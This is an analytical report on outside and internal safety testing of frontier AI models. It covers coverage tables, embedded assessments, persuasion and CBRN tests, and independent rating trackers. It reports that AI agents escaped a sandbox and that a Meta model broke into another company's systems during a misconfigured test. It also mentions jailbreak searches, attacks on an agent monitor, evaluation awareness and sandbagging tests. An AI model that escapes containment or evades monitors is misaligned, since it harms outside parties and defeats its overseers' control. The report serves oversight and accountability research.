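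The outside tests of manipulation covered radicalisation, extremism and harms to democracy. Unnamed groups had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on radicalisation and democracy, which Google classed as societal risk at the time. Labelling this work as manipulation ties it to a threshold in Google's safety framework, but also makes the coverage look newer than it is. Google also ran its own study with human participants. Like Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at changing people's beliefs than non-AI material, but it stayed below Google's alert level.

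Some of these details come from Google's 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the newer card refers readers to. Google considers Gemini 3 Pro its last "new" flagship under its framework. Google also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final tests, and that the card's summary did not mention them.

Google also drew on a trial that Panoplia Laboratories ran and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund. Panoplia compared two groups of novices doing laboratory work, one with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other with only the internet. The trial covered an older Gemini model, so it does not count as an outside test of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

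Meta changed the most. Its Llama 4 card did not mention any outside testing before release. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, describes tests by Apollo, which found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch decision. An external red team also found a handful of jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed before launch.

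Meta named more organisations in its survey answer. Scale AI tested whether the model resisted harmful requests, and Handshake AI tested it against jailbreaks. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* confirms that Irregular ran its own cyber tests. Deloitte, Faculty, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biosecurity, and their tasks included describing possible attacks, designing tests and validating results. It is unclear from Meta's description whether any of these four examined the model themselves.

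The EU code cannot fully explain this openness, because Meta declined to sign it in 2025. The other companies that the institute surveyed or researched disclosed little. Z.ai had described outside evaluations in 2025 but said it had commissioned none for GLM-5. The institute found no public mention of pre-release outside testing for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3.

### Coverage marks for the four models

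A dash again means no credited outside work. The marks for Opus 4.7 are based on the institute's list of testers. If the Chinese translation is right, the CBRN and persuasion marks would change to "Unnamed". Google's marks are "Unnamed" because it has not said which testers covered which domains. Outsiders also examined whether Gemini could sabotage AI research, which counts as scheming. Meta gets "Review" for CBRN because its advisers at least helped validate results.

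| Domain | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Developer | Named | Unnamed | Review |
| Cyber | Named | Named | Unnamed | Named |
| Autonomy | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Scheming | Named | Named | Unnamed | Named |
| Safeguards | – | Named | – | Named |
| Persuasion | Developer | Not reported | Unnamed | Not reported |
| Societal and user harms | – | – | – | Developer |

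The lack of outside autonomy tests in these cards is surprising, because external testers had assessed both Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 for autonomy. Some outside work on autonomy continued, as METR measured GPT-5.4's time horizon.

### Later models

Later cards continued to emphasise cyber and scheming. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes cyber range tests by UK AISI. Together with Anthropic's own tests, these showed that the model was better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists an Apollo evaluation of sandbagging and two UK AISI evaluations, one of alignment and one of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour). OpenAI also had unnamed external testers look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, and used more than 700,000 GPU hours of computing time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

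Outside testing can also cause harm. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) describes a cyber test of Muse Spark 1.1, a later Meta model. Irregular, which ran the test, misconfigured it, and the model reached the internet, exploited a weakness in another company's systems and modified them.

### Embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR carried out the first one at a leading AI company in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

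The second assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's internal models escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

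Charnock and colleagues identify three areas that evaluators cannot assess properly through an ordinary interface:

- monitoring: whether the company's monitors cover the agents' important actions, flag harmful ones and pass the warnings to someone who acts on them
- permissions: what the company lets its agents do, and whether they can get around the limits
- alignment over time: whether a model deceives or reward hacks at any stage from training to use, and whether current training methods will still work on more capable models

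An outsider with ordinary access to a company's AI model might discover that it can hide a malicious change in a large program. But the danger also depends on whether the company lets the model edit important code, whether a monitor reads the change, and whether an employee responds to the alert. An evaluator has to see the company's systems and speak to its staff to find out.

Embedded evaluators may also see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and hosting them takes up employees' time. Companies may fear that evaluators will uncover something embarrassing or legally damaging. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take away. They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and disclose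 whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

Evaluators would interview staff, attend meetings, and read logs and incident reports. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. A senior employee would be accountable for the company's response to the findings, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues also want the most serious concerns to eventually go to a government body if the company's own procedures fail.

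Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Both are still promises, and the two completed assessments were small. System cards are a poor place to look for this work because it concerns a company's practices over months rather than one model before release. METR's decision not to test GPT-5.5 shows that this work and pre-release testing can compete for the same few people.

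## Domains that developers tested mostly by themselves

Between 2023 and 2025, outside testers spent most of their limited time on biology, hacking, autonomy and scheming, while developers mostly used their own staff to test for other harms. Developers often had outside help with these tests, such as an expert who wrote questions or contractors who labelled answers, but they ran the tests themselves, decided what counted as a good score and chose what to publish.

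### Persuasion and manipulation

For GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. Participants either heard a political audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either the model or a human. OpenAI then measured how far their party preferences had shifted. The model's clips were 78% as persuasive as human clips, and its conversations were 65% as persuasive as human conversations. A week later, the effect of the model's conversations was only 0.8%, and that of its clips was slightly negative. OpenAI had registered its risk thresholds in advance.

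For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported only tests in which another model played the victim. In one, GPT-4.5 acted as a con artist and GPT-4o as someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of 1,000 conversations, often by asking for just $2 or $3. No other model OpenAI compared got paid as often, though Deep research, OpenAI's research agent, got more money in total. In a second game, GPT-4.5 had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion, and succeeded 72% of the time.

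These games are easy to run and repeat, but fooling GPT-4o is weak evidence that a model can fool people. OpenAI wrote in the same card that it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence also depends on how someone personalises and spreads a message and how often people see it. Less than two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework. xAI still used the secret-word game for Grok 4 that summer, according to the Future of Life Institute.

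Outsiders had a small part in persuasion testing. Professional writers wrote the articles that OpenAI compared with GPT-4o's, and some of its red teamers listed persuasion as a field of expertise. Microsoft tested GPT-5 for persuasion, and unnamed groups tested one of Google's models for manipulation in 2026.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Most published CBRN tests concern biology, so a single mark for CBRN can hide large differences in testing across the four kinds of weapon. The table shows what testing four developers did themselves on chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

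| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | No tests of its own | No tests of its own |
| GPT-4.5 | Ran a public question set but did not publish the score | Ran two question sets by an outside expert |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ran a public question set | Used open-ended questions, led by specialists |
| Grok 4 | Ran a public question set | No test in the Future of Life Institute's summary |

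Anthropic said it ran no chemical tests on Opus 4 because it prioritized biology. It relied on the UK and US institutes for chemical risk analysis and did not publish their findings.

OpenAI ran its nuclear test itself, but Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics relevant to the spread of weapons. The other had 87 harder questions on subjects such as sabotaging a power plant, acquiring radioactive material illegally and evading detectors. On the harder set, GPT-4.5 scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, and deep research scored highest, at 74%.

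OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It pointed out that governments tightly control nuclear material and that enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide. It acknowledged that it could not assess some steps in making a weapon because it had used no classified information, and that a comprehensive test would require the US Department of Energy. The test counts as "Developer" because OpenAI ran it, although Hecla wrote the questions.

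### How to count a secret nuclear test

Anthropic worked with the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment. The pilot ran until February 2025 and also let the agency test Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

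The NNSA probably knows more about nuclear weapons than any other tester in these cards, but readers can't see its results, and Anthropic can see only some of them. OpenAI published its method and some scores but lacked the secret knowledge needed for a full test.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, a month before the red teaming began, so Claude 3 gets "After" for nuclear risk. Based on its card alone, it would get only "Developer" for CBRN. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also get "After", since Axios described its testing as part of a pilot still under way in November. Anthropic does not say when, or whether, the agency tested each later model, so those models do not get "Named".

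A "Named" mark for CBRN also doesn't necessarily cover nuclear risk. Claude Opus 4 has the mark because the US and UK institutes tested it before release, but that doesn't mean anyone had tested its nuclear knowledge by then.

Finally, a secret result can count as coverage but not as evidence of safety. Readers can reasonably infer that qualified people examined some Claude models, but not that these testers found little, because Anthropic would have published nothing either way.

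The partnership did produce one public result. After a year of red teaming, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that permitted sharing it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations automatically, and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. The agency checked the labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the classifier. Because the prompts were artificial, the agency did not have to reveal secrets and Anthropic did not have to hand over users' conversations.

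The classifier wrongly flagged none of the harmless prompts and caught 94.8% of the harmful ones, labelling the other 5.2% as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Anthropic gives the overall accuracy as 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless. The absence of false alarms is therefore based on a fairly small sample.

In real use, the classifier raised some false alarms, including on conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's red teamers, who did not know it was running. This work is closest to "Review" for safeguards, because Anthropic built the classifier and ran the prompts, while the agency checked the labels.

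### Automation of AI research

METR and the government institutes tested whether models could do AI research, but developers also ran tests that only they could easily run. OpenAI, for example, asked its models to reproduce code changes that its employees had made. Each model received the company's code as it stood before the change and a description of what to do, and hidden tests checked the result. Deep research outscored GPT-4.5 by 35 percentage points. OpenAI did not let deep research browse the web during this test because it feared that the company's code would leak. The same risk would make it hard to give the test to an outsider.

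Under its policy, Anthropic checks whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely. It gave Claude Opus 4 tasks such as speeding up the small programs that do the core calculations in AI training. In its best run, Opus 4 made one of these programs about 73 times faster, a record for the test, but it fell short on the hardest version. It also did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a second set of research tasks. Anthropic then surveyed its own researchers, who all agreed that Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

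The survey draws on daily experience of using the model for this work, which outsiders lack. But the respondents work for the company that wanted to release the model, and "entry-level researcher" can be interpreted in many ways.

One of the tests was a task published by an outside group, METR, in which a model must write a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic used it as an early warning, with a threshold of 20% success. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both exceeded the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the task had become too easy to rule anything out. Both models stayed below the threshold on Anthropic's other early-warning test, a set of difficult software repairs.

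The Future of Life Institute found no mention of AI research tests for Meta's, xAI's, DeepSeek's, Z.ai's or Alibaba's models in 2025. For those companies, the lack of outside testing is a smaller problem than the lack of any published developer test to check.

### Child safety, bias and privacy

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on child safety topics, including grooming, sexualisation and child marriage. The tests used single requests, requests whose purpose was unclear, and longer conversations. People wrote some of the prompts and software generated others, and the prompts represented a range of imagined users. An early version of the model sometimes gave too much detail before the user's purpose was clear. The testers reported this to the team training the model, and later versions improved.

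This shows that internal testing can find a problem early enough to fix it. However, Anthropic says only that the final result was "similar" to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and gives no failure rate for either model. Subject-matter experts helped shape the unclear requests, but Anthropic does not say in the card whether these experts came from outside the company.

Developers published more numbers on bias, partly because academic researchers had already made a test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of its questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the right response is "unknown", and a model that picks a person may be relying on a stereotype. Other questions contain the answer along with a detail that might lead a biased model to answer incorrectly.

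| Model | Accuracy when the answer is unknown | Accuracy when the answer is given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 99.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 74% |
| o1 | 96% | 93% |

Each company ran the test itself, perhaps with different settings, so small differences between Claude and the OpenAI models mean little. But the questions are public, so an outsider can repeat the test on a released model.

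Anthropic also compared Claude's answers to opposing political requests, such as arguments for and against more gun regulation. Human raters found occasional minor differences, mostly in length or style. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o's voice mode worked equally well for 27 speakers from many countries. It performed slightly but not significantly worse with them than with its standard voices. Outside researchers and speakers of African languages helped OpenAI create tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba.

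The same card describes an unusual privacy problem. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o answered in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built a filter that compares the model's speech with a set of approved voices and ends the conversation if they do not match. The filter caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's tests. These tests do not measure whether the model can repeat private information from its training data, which is a different privacy risk.

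### Emotional reliance and mental health

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o discussed what might happen if users bonded with the voice mode, but it reported no measurement of emotional reliance. It said users might need less human contact, which could help lonely people but damage healthy relationships. A model that lets people interrupt whenever they like might also change how they treat one another. OpenAI called for internal and academic studies with more varied users.

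Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 came closer to covering mental health. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts that broke its rules or came close to doing so, including requests about suicide and self-harm. Another model graded the answers. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of the clearly forbidden requests, but Anthropic gives no separate figure for self-harm. In longer conversations, Anthropic found that letting Opus 4 reason first helped the model recognise signs of self-harm. The card mentions no outside help with these tests.

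Tests of whether a model refuses to give dangerous instructions can't detect a person becoming dependent on a chatbot over months of harmless replies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which matters when someone is distressed or deluded. But these tests examine only the model's answers, not what happens to the user. Among the tests by named outsiders in the 2025 cards, only Microsoft's work on GPT-5 covered emotional dependence.

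### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares developers' reporting with outside research on a much larger scale. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came entirely from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and others' models.

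The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions:

- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as "we check for bias"
- 2: a concrete result with little about the method
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context

On the adjusted scale for environmental and financial costs, a report could score points for describing the hardware. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

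Part of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues built the sample. A developer's report scored 0 for every dimension it left out, while an outside study entered the sample only if it had evaluated something. They also limited their search for outside papers to peer-reviewed work. The averages are therefore stronger evidence that developers leave a lot out than that outsiders do better work when both run a test. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was.

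The figures for each dimension are more informative. One outside study can count many times in the last column if it evaluated several models.

| Dimension | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
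| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders can study hate speech or bias by using a released model, but they cannot find out what a company paid its moderators unless someone discloses it. Researchers can estimate energy use, though they need the company's data for a reliable figure.

Developers' reporting also declined in some areas. Meta described its bias tests in detail for Llama 1 and Llama 2 but only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The average for bias was less steady, falling to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rising to 1.09 in the third, its highest since early 2023. That quarter included only 11 models, so it's too early to call the rise a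 recovery.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about why companies report so little. Five worked for companies, and the others for nonprofits, universities or a civil society group. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The same person said bias was not a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. An academic said business customers worry more about toxic output, which can embarrass them, than about bias or unequal performance.

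The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, and ten people cannot represent the industry. But the interviewees' accounts match the reports, where sensitive content gets the most attention.

### Why outsiders were missing

Secrecy is a well-supported explanation in nuclear risk, where both OpenAI and Anthropic describe limits on what they can know or share. But it mostly explains why results stay unpublished. For Anthropic, secrecy was a reason to bring in an outsider, because only the government had the necessary information. Commercial secrecy better explains the lack of outside tests on a company's own code. Neither kind of secrecy explains why so few outsiders tested for bias before release.

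**A shortage of qualified testers** may also explain why developers tested for weapons risks mostly by themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says governments have deep national security expertise that companies would otherwise lack. METR's limited capacity was part of the reason it did not evaluate GPT-5.5. But the hundreds of outside bias evaluations in Reuel and colleagues' sample show that many people know how to test for bias, and developers could have invited some of them to do so before release.

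**Short release schedules** probably matter most for effects that develop slowly. METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days, the same time OpenAI waited before the follow-up in its GPT-4o persuasion study. A study of emotional dependence would take much longer. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives lack of time as its reason for testing these harms without outside testers. Lack of time also explains less about bias testing, since a tester can run a set of bias questions within a few days.

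Statements from developers and interviewees support **the lack of an agreed test** as an explanation. OpenAI admitted that its persuasion tests missed much of what makes influence work in practice. An interviewee who evaluates models for a company said that most social impacts lacked meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones took a lot of time. This helps explain the gaps on privacy and emotional reliance, but not why developers say so little about bias, which has had a standard test since 2021.

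Developers' own choices are the explanation with the most direct evidence. Anthropic wrote that it prioritized biology over chemical weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. Companies that once published environmental figures stopped, although they knew how to produce them. Such choices can be reasonable, because a pandemic could kill far more people than most chemical attacks and a company has a limited number of experts. But the interviews suggest that these choices depend on reputation and sales as well as the size of the risk.

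### When internal testing may be enough

Developers have advantages as testers. They can examine every version of a model during training and fix problems before release, as Anthropic did with child safety. They also have access to code and staff that an outsider would need months to get to know. After release, outsiders can check the product for harms that appear in ordinary use. If a company reports that its model gets 95% of a public set of bias questions right, a university can repeat the test without the company's permission, so an outside test before release would add little to that result.

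The main objection to self-testing is that a developer has reasons to be lenient, because a bad result can delay a release, put off customers or attract regulators. Even an honest team might stop looking for problems once the scores seem acceptable, or compare a new model only with the company's previous one, so that "similar" sounds reassuring even if both are poor. The team also decides what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic may well have been right that METR's task had become too easy, but it discounted the result without needing anyone outside the company to agree.

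The cards do not prove that developers test leniently. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's persuasion risk as medium when a low rating would have been more convenient, and Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. But the companies chose which results to publish, so the cards can't show how often the companies withheld less convenient ones.

Relying on internal tests is easiest to justify when outsiders can repeat them soon after release and the harm builds slowly enough for a correction to help. Standard bias questions mostly meet both conditions. Tests of a model's ability to do AI research don't meet the first if they use private code. Tests of nuclear risk meet neither, because their details are secret and a user might need dangerous information only once. Emotional reliance is harder to classify. Outsiders can study users after release, but by then people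 may already depend on the product, and the company holds the records that would show how many.

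## What the outside trackers measured and where they differ

Several outside groups rate AI companies' safety work. None of them counts testers by risk domain, so their ratings can't directly confirm or refute the coverage marks. Most of the ratings, which use different criteria, give outside testing very little weight, either because they cover something else or because outside testing is one small item among dozens.

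### What companies promise

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates safety frameworks, the policies in which companies explain how they will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard.

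The researchers read only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also covered system cards and research papers. The group dropped both because cards vary so much in detail, because companies that publish more would have an advantage, and because a card may describe a single exercise instead of a lasting commitment. Under this method, OpenAI gets no credit for having nine outside organisations test GPT-5 unless its framework promises such testing.

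The criteria cover outsiders mainly in two places. One set of criteria covers whether third parties will search for risks that nobody has listed yet, with the right expertise and enough time. A governance criterion covers external audits. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published five companies' scores on the third-party search in July 2025, using SaferAI's scheme. The other columns come from Stelling and colleagues' later assessment.

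| Company | Whole framework | Governance, including audits | Third-party search for unknown risks (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 3% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% |

The zeros mean that the frameworks hardly mention using outsiders to discover new kinds of risk. People outside these companies may still have red teamed their models. The item made up 30% of a group worth 20% of a dimension worth 25% of the overall score, so a company that went from 0% to 100% on it would have gained only 1.5 percentage points overall.

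Stelling and colleagues give companies less credit for commitments worded "we may consider" than for those worded "we will". This lowers scores for outside testing, since the leading companies hedge their promises to use it. On some criteria, though, a company can get full marks by having third parties do a thorough evaluation instead of doing one itself.

Even the best frameworks score badly. The median is 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. The researchers say they deliberately set a demanding standard, based on industries that have managed danger for decades.

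The researchers also admit that a company's practice can differ from its framework. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company could also score well for promising an audit and then hire an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. The researchers disclose that SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest, having helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

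### What companies report

STREAM is a checklist of what to report about chemical and biological tests, such as the number of questions, the version of the model tested, which protections were active and how human experts performed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to compare the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time.

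For each benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks), the researchers judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. For most benchmarks, two of them did this independently, then all three discussed the results. Because time was short, only one initially assessed the Gemini report. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the scores.

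At least one report satisfied 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but individual benchmarks did much worse:

- In the o3 report, the test on finding errors in laboratory procedures met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. A set of long questions on biological threats met 8 of 22.
- No benchmark in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23.
- No benchmark in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report met more than 5 of 19.

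None of the reports gave an example question, fully explained how the company drew out the model's abilities, or named a specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, but when Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

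That virology test also shows what an outside tester can add. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio later asked both models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier single-answer version had not revealed. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI was not careless in using the easier version.

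The comparison does not score outside testing itself. It leaves out red teaming and trials with human participants, and a developer can satisfy almost everything on the checklist by carefully reporting tests it ran alone. Outsiders matter mainly when a company withholds details for security reasons, since the item still counts if a third party vouches for those details. Reed and colleagues also warn that three reports on one domain may not represent the industry, and that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements.

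### Whether the results support the conclusions

A report can describe a test fully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch started a second site in 2025, AI Safety Claims, to examine this problem. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he argued that companies seldom explain why their models' results, which often look strong, are compatible with safety, and that they test their models in ways that understate what the models can do.

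OpenAI's biology tests of o3 are his main example of the first problem. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, which announced the site, points out that o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests. On the fourth, it did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to its limit. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say how it reached this judgement or which results would have changed it.

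His evidence for the second problem comes largely from outsiders who got higher scores than the developer:

| Test | Developer's result | Outsiders' result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of METR's RE-Bench | Anthropic scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 21% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 24% | METR had scored the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 51% |
| A test in CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of hacking tests | 5% | 100%, after researchers let the model reason in writing and use tools |

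If METR's figure is comparable, the way Anthropic ran the test affected the score far more than the difference between the two models did. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable because its infrastructure was different. Stein-Perlman found this explanation evasive but conceded that METR's way of reporting results was complicated and that he had not investigated it. The Meta example is clearer, because simple changes to the test undermined Meta's conclusion from its low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking and defence.

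He also objected to Anthropic giving models only one attempt at some programming tasks. The company had planned to allow ten, reasoning that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. He acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed, and that he could not yet explain that person's view well.

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, is more favorable to Anthropic. Epoch found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in applying its stricter ASL-3 protections. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's main complaint, because uncertain evidence can justify precautions and still be too weak to show that a model is safe.

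The follow-up post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Their case for safety therefore depended on blocking misuse and preventing theft of the models. The post credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with publishing decent evidence that their filters were robust, but said Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own. Nobody had published an outside assessment of xAI's filters. Once a company makes this kind of argument, an outside test of its safeguards matters more than another outside test of its model's biology knowledge.

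### AI Lab Watch's scorecard

Stein-Perlman's other site rates companies' whole approach to extreme risks. He had complained in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, his May 2024 post, about how little access outsiders got, but his scorecard has no separate category for outside testing. AI Lab Watch (2025) gave these scores to the three leading companies as of July 13, 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
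|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta scored 5% overall, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. OpenAI did better than Google DeepMind in risk assessment and in sharing information, the two categories closest to what a system card contains. Google DeepMind still came second overall, ahead of OpenAI, mostly because of its safety research and planning, so its higher rank is not evidence that it tested its models better or let outsiders test them more.

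In a separate checklist, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, Stein-Perlman repeated his call for deep access before release. He added that companies should let outside evaluators publish their results and should ideally use those results in their own risk assessments.

He collects public information and sets the weights himself, based on how important each category is and how informative the available evidence is. He calls the scores "largely judgment calls" and endorses his written comments more than the numbers. When a reader of *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* asked why the site had so many numbers in that case, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

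Both of his sites are also out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated AI Safety Claims on September 1, 2025 and AI Lab Watch two weeks later. The July scores predate the Grok 4 model card, so xAI's 1% for risk assessment does not reflect the tests in that card.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute gives outside testing more room than the other trackers do. The fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Risk assessment is one of the domains, and three of its six indicators concern outsiders:

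- Pre-deployment External Safety Testing covers who tested the model, how much access they had and how independent they were. Independence includes the freedom to choose methods and publish results.
- Independent Review of Safety Evaluations covers whether outside experts checked the accuracy of the company's own tests, their quality and the conclusions the company drew from them.
- Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities covers rewards for people who report weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biology questions. xAI's programme excludes the model's behaviour and covers only ordinary security flaws.

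Bug bounties often run after release, so a system card may say little about them even when many outsiders take part.

The institute's staff gather public documents and send each company a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, six of them on outside testing, and five of the nine companies answered. Seven experts then read the evidence. Each expert gives a company one letter grade per domain and decides how much weight each indicator deserves. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the domains. If an expert weighted all six risk-assessment indicators equally, outside testing and outside review together would make up a third of the risk-assessment grade and about 6% of the overall result, but an expert could also give them almost no weight.

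The survey includes facts that system cards leave out. In 2026 the institute asked companies for the first time about their evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties to them. OpenAI listed CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependence on it. It listed Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio only among the testers without governance ties. This suggests that those three have some financial connection to OpenAI, probably payment for their work, but the institute cannot check any company's answers.

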